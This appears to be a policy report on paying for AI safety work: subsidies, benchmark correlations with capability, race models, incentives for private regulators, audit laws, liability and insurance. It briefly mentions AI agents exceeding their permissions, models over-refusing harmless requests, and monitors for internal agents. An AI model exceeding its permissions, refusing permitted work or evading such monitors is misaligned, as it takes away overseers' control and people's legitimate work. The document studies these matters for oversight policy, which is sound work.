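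One answer is to let an independent committee revise the standard. But if the committee can revise it at any time, suppliers may fear a change just as they are about to succeed. Fixed review dates would help, as would a rule that any device already in formal testing is judged by the old standard.

The buyer could also reserve the right to cancel for a fee. Suppose a supplier expects a 40% chance that the buyer will cancel after the device has passed its tests. At $40,000 per device, the supplier's expected margin falls from $40 million to $24 million, and it won't invest. If the buyer promises to pay $40 million for canceling after the device has passed, the supplier's expected return rises to $30.4 million, just enough to go ahead. If the device became obsolete, the buyer could then cancel and lose $40 million instead of $200 million.

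## How can the money be kept on safety rather than on more capable AI?

A buyer who orders devices that block AI training knows roughly what the money will pay for. A grant or tax credit for safety research is harder to target, because the same research can make AI both safer and more capable. Suppose a developer wants $2 million to train its model to follow instructions more reliably. An AI agent that always obeys an order not to delete files is safer, but it is also a better office assistant, so the developer can charge more for it.

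A capability spillover is a gain in general ability that comes from a safety project. Researchers disagree about whether training AI to follow instructions counts as safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives making systems follow user instructions as an example of safety and security research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) counts instruction-following as a capability, alongside mathematics and college-level knowledge, that safety training should leave intact.

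### Are spillovers a cost or a benefit?

Some researchers think safety funding defeats its purpose when the work it supports also makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that problems which shrink as models become more capable need less attention from safety researchers, because developers will make models more capable anyway. More capable models can also do more harm in the wrong hands. A companion post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, adds that once AI is automating AI research, developers may set aside little computing power for safety, so they shouldn't spend that share on goals that amount to greater intelligence.

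The opposing view is that safety work has to be useful or nobody will adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes worries about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, so research that eases those worries also helps innovation. A developer will install a safeguard that customers like, but may remove one that makes its product worse.

The right view depends on what the project is worth to the developer. If the $2 million project would bring in $3 million, the developer should do it anyway, and a grant would achieve nothing. If it would bring in $1.5 million, a grant of slightly over $0.5 million would be enough. If it would bring in nothing, the funder would have to pay the full cost and then persuade somebody to use the result. A subsidy achieves the most per dollar on work that almost pays for itself, as long as the added capability doesn't create more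 risk than the work removes. But only the developer knows how much revenue to expect, and it has a reason to understate the figure.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory research is a better target for a subsidy because companies probably do too little of it.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues tried to settle such arguments with data. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, rescaled each test to the same average and spread, and put the results in a table B with one row per model. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the set of weights, PC₁, that best captured the differences between models. The capabilities score of model i is

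(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are the same, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour:

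| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
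| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. A developer could raise these scores by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and warn that researchers have a similar incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants.

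The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject being measured. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. In chat models, calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but a 20.1% correlation when measured by a metric that leaves accuracy out.

These correlations don't show what any particular research project would do. If the developers of the most capable models also gave them the most safety training, capability and safety scores would rise together even if capability had no effect on safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability. The study also left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden triggers because they lacked established benchmarks, so it is little help in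 judging interpretability research or many monitoring tools.

### What newer studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks, and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings. Its results partly confirm the earlier study. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on these tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise them for refusing harmless requests. A funder who rewarded only refusals could pay for a model that refuses too much.

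*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when safe and unsafe records were weighted equally, but only 0.16 when the score counted just the safe records that a model correctly judged safe. On R-Judge's official metric, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

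Wang and colleagues also show why such checks need many models. With seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

Other recent work finds little connection between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built on human rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict.

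All of this is consistent with Ren and colleagues, who also found low and negative correlations on many tests. But it makes it risky to approve or reject a whole research area because of one benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the ability that lets a model teach chemistry can also help someone do harm. A model's safety therefore depends partly on who uses it and how.

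### SafeBench's attempt

The Center for AI Safety, where most of Ren's co-authors worked, had already faced this problem as a funder. Its SafeBench competition required entries to separate safety clearly from capabilities and excluded benchmarks released before the competition opened. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of competitions, gives the judging criteria, which included whether progress on the benchmark would be beneficial. The listed criteria set no numerical limit on a benchmark's correlation with capabilities, so the judges had to decide how much was acceptable.

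Cybench, a hacking test that was one of the winners, shows why a numerical limit might have been a mistake. More capable models naturally score higher on it, which is fine for a warning system, but developers shouldn't train their models to do well on it. The companion post to the *Safetywashing* study makes the same distinction and excludes tests of dangerous capabilities from its criticism.

### Five ways to draw the line

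A list of research areas is the easiest rule to administer. The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight areas, and the instruction-following project could qualify as alignment, human-AI collaboration or perhaps safety, which covers robustness. The developer would choose the best fit. Even a narrower list might not help much, because one area can contain conflicting goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) asks, for example, whether research that reduces false statements also improves the abilities a model would need to deceive people.

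A test of results could credit the project only for the safety gain that greater capability doesn't explain. One possible measure is

D = (S₁ − S₀) − b · (C₁ − C₀)

S is the model's safety score and C is its capabilities score, each measured before and after the project, and b is how much S usually rises with each point of C in existing models. Suppose the share of orders not to do something that the model obeys rises from 90% to 96%, while its capabilities score rises by five points. If b is 0.4, the capability gain accounts for two of the six points, and the funder pays for the other four, which are D. But if the funder measured safety with MT-Bench, which tracks capabilities closely, D would probably be near zero. The test also can't be used to choose between grant applications, because it requires scores from after the project, and developers may train for it, as they do with prize rules.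 A cautious funder might also cap the rise in C.

A funder can instead name the tool or threat it cares about. Open Philanthropy did this with a call for work on capability evaluations, and Longview did it with a call on chip hardware. The instruction-following project wouldn't qualify for either, but it might qualify for a call on ways to stop agents exceeding their permissions. The developer would then have to focus on preventing forbidden actions rather than on formatting spreadsheets better. This approach excludes a lot of ordinary product work, but it also excludes good ideas about threats the funder hasn't thought of.

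An expert panel could ask what the developer would do without the money, which no benchmark can show. The panel might fund the work on forbidden actions and reject the rest. Another panel could easily decide differently, since two papers from the same year classify instruction-following differently, one as safety and the other as capability. Ren and colleagues also complain that people tend to accept work as safety research because a well-known safety team did it. Hiding applicants' names would reduce this problem, though in a small field reviewers may guess them.

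The last option is to limit who can receive the money. If frontier developers were ineligible, this project would get nothing, which is reasonable if the developer would do the work anyway. But a university could do similar research and publish it, and every developer could then use the method to improve its products. Excluding developers is therefore better at avoiding paying for work that would happen anyway than at preventing safety research from improving products. It also rules out research that only developers can do. Haykel describes the proposed US credit as being for developers of frontier models, which is the opposite rule.

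The best combination for a grant programme seems to be a named threat and an expert panel, with a test of results to decide any final payment. A tax authority can't run a panel for every claim, so it would need a much narrower list than the one proposed in 2025.

### Does it help to fund the careful developer?

A funder might skip the classification of projects and support whichever developer cares most about safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show how this could go wrong. In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Developer i's performance and safety are

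pᵢ = B · Xₚ^β

sᵢ = A · Xₛ^α · pᵢ^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing a developer uses for performance and safety, A and B are its productivity, and α and β measure how fast the returns grow. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its chance of avoiding disaster is s/(1 + s), where s is its level of safety, and a disaster hurts everyone.

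If a developer increases both kinds of spending by a factor of c, its safety, s, changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all the computing cuts s by about 16% when θ is 1.5 and raises it by about 19% when θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing for identical competitors therefore makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, because each of them can spend the saving on performance.

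Funding only the more careful developer can also lead its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the extra safety spending may not make up for this. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often lowers overall safety.

Which developer it is better to subsidise depends on what makes a developer safety-conscious, how far apart the competitors are, and who can cause a disaster. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the careful one. If every competitor can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one is no longer reliably better. If a developer is careful because it expects a disaster to harm it more, it is often better to subsidise its less worried rival. The rival can then worry less about losing the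 race and spend more on safety, and the careful developer won't cut its safety spending as much to compete.

In the model, a big enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the subsidized developer can be careful without falling behind. In practice, a government would have to pick a monopolist. The result also fails if developers value more capable AI for its own sake as well as for winning. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them, so the model is more useful as a warning than as a guide to whom to fund. The warning applies most to unrestricted computing credits, which a developer can use either for safety or for more capable AI.

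Even money that goes to safety can speed up a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the developers respond to the lower danger by raising the share of computing they devote to capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. These percentages come from the scenario and aren't forecasts. No definition of safety research could exclude this kind of spillover, because the research itself adds nothing to capabilities.

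### When the money raises salaries

A subsidy can also go into higher pay for researchers who were already doing the work. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that US federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, and concluded that ignoring this could make estimates of the benefits of research policy 30–50% too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for employers that get no subsidy, so they may do less of it.

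Extra funding for AI verification could raise salaries more than it increases research, because the field has barely 50 people worldwide by one optimistic count. Suppose 50 specialists earn $300,000 a year each, or $15 million in total, and a funder adds $5 million a year for salaries. If nobody new can do the work, average pay rises to $400,000 and the amount of research stays the same. If each 10% rise in pay attracts 5% more specialists, pay rises by about 21% and the field gains only about five people. Fellowships and training would add more people, though more slowly.

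A safety team that hires from a capabilities team may slow capabilities research a little, but one that hires from a non-profit evaluator weakens outside oversight. A subsidy that only frontier developers can claim makes hiring from evaluators more likely, because it helps developers outbid them for the same people.

Computing power is less scarce in this sense. Jensen and colleagues note that developers can respond to a change in its price more easily than to a change in researchers' wages. AI systems can now do some safety research, which makes computing a better substitute for staff. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tests such automated research on ten faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that safety research may be harder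 to speed up than capabilities research because it is harder to measure. Human specialists will probably remain scarce for the work that is hardest to measure, where funders also have the most trouble telling safety research from capabilities research.

### Conditions and their costs

Publication lets outsiders check the work, but it also gives competitors any capability gain. Even a warning can help them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a company that can report a hazard. The report may lead others to take precautions, or it may speed up a rival's research. In the model, if the report speeds up the rival enough, any subsidy for reporting raises the risk of an accident. Funders could let researchers send sensitive results only to a government institute or vetted evaluators, but then fewer people can check the work.

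Independent testing makes it harder for a developer to choose a flattering benchmark. The computing can be cheap. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips for their whole study, which would cost about $4,200 at an assumed $4 an hour, not counting staff or fees for commercial models. They also published their data, so anyone designing a new benchmark can cheaply compare it with the existing ones. Testing an unreleased model still requires the developer's permission.

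Paying in stages would let a funder stop if a project shifted towards capabilities. For the instruction-following project, the funder might pay $1 million at the start, $500,000 when the developer publishes its method, and $500,000 if an independent test finds a large enough D. Small teams may struggle to wait for the later payments. Making the last payment depend on the test result also penalises honest attempts that fail, so that payment should be smaller for exploratory research.

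Spending floors require a developer to devote a minimum share of its resources to safety. In Gan's scenario, raising every developer's safety share of computing from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the developers also raise their capabilities share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety investments for a general-purpose developer and the companies that adapt its technology, and finds that floors set too low can backfire. Floors, like tax credits, also give developers a reason to call more of their work safety research. Tsoy, who also models safety regulation, assumes that audits and fines enforce it perfectly. A real regulator would have to decide how to count the instruction-following project before it could tell whether the developer had met the floor.

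Expiry dates force a funder to reconsider what counts as safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation chose ten years for its credit, to give companies time to plan and Congress a reason to review the results, but ten years is a long time in AI. According to the companion post, TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability in weaker models than it did by 2024. Instruction-following could also become something every developer pays for, if it hasn't already. Congress could keep the ten-year limit but have officials revise the list of qualifying work every two years, letting approved projects finish under the old rules. Companies would then be less willing to plan long projects and would have a new reason to lobby every two years.

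## Can rewards work without legal requirements?

Even when funding is spent only on safety, it can pay for a good tool that nobody uses. Suppose a prize leads someone to build software that monitors the AI agents a developer uses internally. Running the software would cost the developer $3 million a year, because it needs engineers and slows the agents down. It would prevent accidents that cost the developer $1 million a year and cost other people $10 million. Society would gain if the developer used it, but the developer would lose $2 million a year.

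The developer will use the monitor only if

b + q · F ≥ k

where b is its own yearly benefit, k is the yearly cost, F is the penalty for going without the monitor, and q is the chance of having to pay that penalty. Once the software exists, the prize has no effect on any of these. A yearly subsidy of $2 million would close the gap for as long as somebody kept paying it. A legal duty would close it if q · F came to at least $2 million.

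A tool that mainly protects outsiders, unlike many security products, will go unused unless someone keeps paying for it or requires the developer to use it.

### Which should come first?

A foundation can launch a prize within months, and only teams that want the money have to take part. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, the funder has wasted some money, whereas a bad rule could hold back useful products for years. A rule also needs a workable test. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to construct. If a government demands audits before anyone can do them well, the audits companies buy may be mostly paperwork.

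Recent American experience doesn't clearly support the argument, made by supporters of rewards, that rewards are politically easier than legal requirements. New York enacted a duty to hire auditors and then dropped it, but Illinois passed one with little opposition. According to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, the House vote was unanimous, only five Republicans opposed the bill in the Senate, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. No bill appears to have followed the March 2025 proposal for an AI safety tax credit.

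The main advantage of a legal requirement is that it applies even to the company that cares least about safety, which is also the least likely to join a voluntary scheme. It also means that a careful developer isn't the only one losing $2 million a year. And it can give toolmakers customers every year, whereas a grant programme may end after one round.

### Rewards and penalties in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model. Two companies race to finish a powerful AI product, which takes a safe company about 100 rounds of work. In each round, a safe company pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe company skips them and moves at a faster speed s. The first to finish wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it.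 An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p, the risk of disaster. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

Two unsafe companies finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. They therefore do worse than two safe companies if

p > 1 − 1/s

That isn't enough to make companies choose safety, because an unsafe company beats a safe one to the whole prize. Safe conduct spreads without help only if

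p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from comparing what unsafe and safe companies can win against each type of rival. An unsafe company can win a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5. A safe company gets half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. The unsafe total is three times as large, before allowing for speed and disasters.

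If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the companies gain by taking the risk. Above 78%, they choose safety anyway. In between, both would be better off if they took precautions, but skipping them spreads. Han and colleagues consider intervention necessary only in this middle range.

The companies themselves provide the incentives in this model. A safe company can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action costs it some of its own speed. A company that gives rewards can displace an unsafe one if

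p > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s)

where g is the speed that the rewarded company gains and h is the speed that the giver loses. If g is 3 and h is 1.5, the 78% threshold falls to 44%. If g and h are equal, it doesn't fall at all, so rewards have to be efficient. Penalties can work even when they cost the punisher as much speed as they take from the target. If they are strong enough to stop an unsafe rival completely, they favour safety across the whole middle range.

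But cheap, powerful penalties also discourage risks below 33%, which are worth taking in the model. Rewards don't have this side effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards look like the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may work better once it is clearly high.

I would be cautious about applying this to AI policy.

A disaster in the model harms only the company that caused it, so a 30% risk can count as worthwhile no matter how many hospitals the disaster would harm. Including harm to others would lower the first threshold and weaken the case for rewards. The reward in the model is faster AI development, which is very different from paying for a monitor. The model also assumes that companies can see in each round whether their rival was safe, which in reality would require AI verification technology.

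In the model, a company that pays to help safe rivals always does worse than one that accepts help without giving any, so rewarders remain rare. A government or foundation might therefore have to provide the rewards.

### Paying private regulators

Some governments may prefer to license private companies to do the checking. In a "regulatory market", the government sets safety targets and requires each AI company to hire one of several competing private regulators to show that it meets those targets. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to study how a government should pay these regulators.

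Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the paper's main example, investing costs 1 unit and lets the regulator catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. A regulator that doesn't invest catches none. AI companies see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe. A company caught being unsafe usually has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

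The government can't tell good regulators from bad ones in advance, and paying all of them the same amount would leave the bad ones better off. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that a regulator missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators' expected profits are:

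| What AI companies do | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: bad regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: bad regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator deters companies from acting unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. The public still sees licensed regulators at work and may assume it is protected. Bova and colleagues expect such regulators to overlook new risks, as credit rating agencies did before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

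Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator earns 0.2 for deterring unsafe conduct, while a bad one loses its payment. The payment has to exceed

C/(1 − m²)

where C is the extra cost of being good and m is the chance that a bad regulator catches an unsafe company. If m is zero, the payment only has to exceed the cost. If m is 50%, it has to be more than a third larger than the cost.

The vigilant incentive has its own weakness. If companies become safe out of habit, a bad regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, as the first row shows. Some regulators then stop investing, and unsafe conduct can return. The government also needs enough expertise to discover what its regulators have missed. Bova and colleagues add that companies may not want to enter a business in which one missed failure could ruin them.

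In the model, a government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe conduct, but it also punished more risks that were worth taking under the model's assumptions. That disadvantage shrinks when AI can seriously harm outsiders.

These results don't mean that AI companies should stop paying bounties for jailbreaks, because the flaws a bounty hunter looks for exist whether or not the company is trying to be safe. The problem arises when a regulator depends on bounties for its income and companies can adjust their conduct to its effort. Unannounced checks by a randomly chosen regulator might reduce the problem. The model assumes that companies are legally required to hire a regulator, so it offers no evidence that vigilant incentives would work without that requirement.

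### Who has to hire an auditor?

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026 and promised in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to announce controls so that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Developers could buy monitoring tools to meet this second promise.

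The AI labs' promises to hire auditors are voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor in December and give it very little access in January. When the companies signed the accord, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

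Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois law requires audits of developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state. Failing to get an audit can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

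The auditors will check whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If the developer in the earlier example promised to run the $3 million monitor, breaking that promise would be cheaper than keeping it, even if the state was certain to fine it $1 million. With a $3 million fine, breaking the promise would stop saving money only if the chance of a full fine was at least two in three. A bad audit report could do more damage than the fine, but the developer could avoid both by leaving the monitor out of its framework. The law therefore creates more reliable demand for auditors than for the tools they might recommend.

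Demand that depends on a legal requirement can disappear quickly, as it did in New York. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, required annual third-party audits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amended version signed in March 2026 removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. When the law takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing their models, but they won't have to hire any.

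California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws signed in September. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't do the audits it covers. In Xinhua's account, neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, but the laws could make an audit worth more to a company that wants one or needs one for another state.

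Toolmakers also have to consider whether Congress will override the states. A draft bill from two House members in June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Suppose a start-up would spend $4 million on audit software and earn $10 million from it only if the Illinois duty survives. To expect to break even, the start-up would need to be at least 40% confident that the duty will survive.

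The EU has much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to document the results. The Act lets companies do this testing themselves, but a voluntary code of practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so even a 1% chance of paying the maximum would outweigh the cost of the monitor.

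### Legal protection as a reward

Governments can also reward companies without spending public money. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, proposes that a company checked by an authorised verifier should gain a rebuttable presumption of due care. If someone sued the company over harm caused by its AI, the court would assume the company had taken proper care unless the claimant produced strong enough evidence that it hadn't.

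Suppose the developer with the $3 million monitor faces claims averaging $10 million a year and normally loses 40% of them, which costs it $4 million. If the presumption cuts the share it loses to 15%, the developer saves $2.5 million a year. A verifier that requires the monitor could then persuade the developer to run it, as long as the verifier charges less than $0.5 million.

A lenient verifier could offer the same legal protection without requiring the monitor. The developer would save the $2.5 million and have no reason to choose the stricter verifier. Bova and colleagues likewise expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably.

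The other objection is that the presumption weakens liability. The developer saves $2.5 million that injured people would otherwise receive. In return, outsiders avoid $10 million of harm if the verifier is strict, but get nothing if it is lenient. Claimants may also struggle to rebut the presumption, because the company usually holds the evidence.

Supporters can reply that the government would license the verifiers and could withdraw a licence from any that missed serious problems, which would work much like a vigilant incentive. The law could give claimants the full audit report. The state could also assign verifiers and charge developers for them, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large developers for the cost of running its law.

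Verifiers can depend on developers in other ways. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the evaluator METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's own models. A small verifier might be reluctant to upset a company that provides so much. If the law required developers to give every authorised verifier this access, verifiers would not have to rely on a developer's goodwill to get it.

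The presumption doesn't appear to have become law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, but Xinhua's account of the signed version mentions no protection from lawsuits. In July, Fathom (2026) welcomed the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on independent verification, but it isn't law either.

### Protecting outside researchers

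A researcher who tests a commercial model without permission may break its terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account or sue, and a university may forbid the work to avoid the risk. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test models in good faith. It would cost the government almost nothing and would most help people who can't get a contract or an invitation from the developer.

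Companies object that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. The law could deal with this by protecting only people who register beforehand, avoid other users' data and report dangerous findings privately. These conditions would exclude some honest researchers but make it much harder for attackers to use the protection as an excuse afterwards.

The United States has only part of such a system. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue the researchers, and the policy may not cover tests for problems such as bias or deception. State AI laws have focused on insiders. Illinois and California protect employees who report certain dangers, while New York removed similar protections from its law in March.

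### Lower insurance premiums

Insurers could reward a company every year for using an oversight tool by charging it a lower premium. Suppose a business has a 5% chance each year of owing $20 million because its AI agent harms a customer, and a monitor cuts that chance to 3%. The expected annual loss falls from $1 million to $600,000, so an insurer could reduce the premium by up to $400,000. The full reduction would more than cover a monitor that costs $300,000.

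The insurer first has to know that the monitor works. To distinguish a 5% annual accident rate from a 3% rate with reasonable confidence, it would need records covering about 1,500 company-years with the monitor and another 1,500 without it. An insurer with thousands of business customers could collect those records fairly quickly if the technology didn't change in the meantime, but collecting them from only six frontier developers would take 500 years.

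When insurers have few claims to go on, they can set prices using inspections, near misses and test results, as they do for other rare accidents. They still have to rely heavily on judgment, and they need the kind of reliable tests that oversight funding is supposed to produce. Very large disasters are even harder to insure because the damage could exceed what the insurer or the developer can pay.

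Insurers don't need a new law to offer a discount, but the discount depends on liability law. If a presumption of due care halved the chance that the business had to pay for an accident, the monitor would save the insurer only $200,000 a year, and the business would no longer buy it for the discount alone. A government that offered both rewards could therefore end up with fewer monitors in use than if it had left liability law unchanged.
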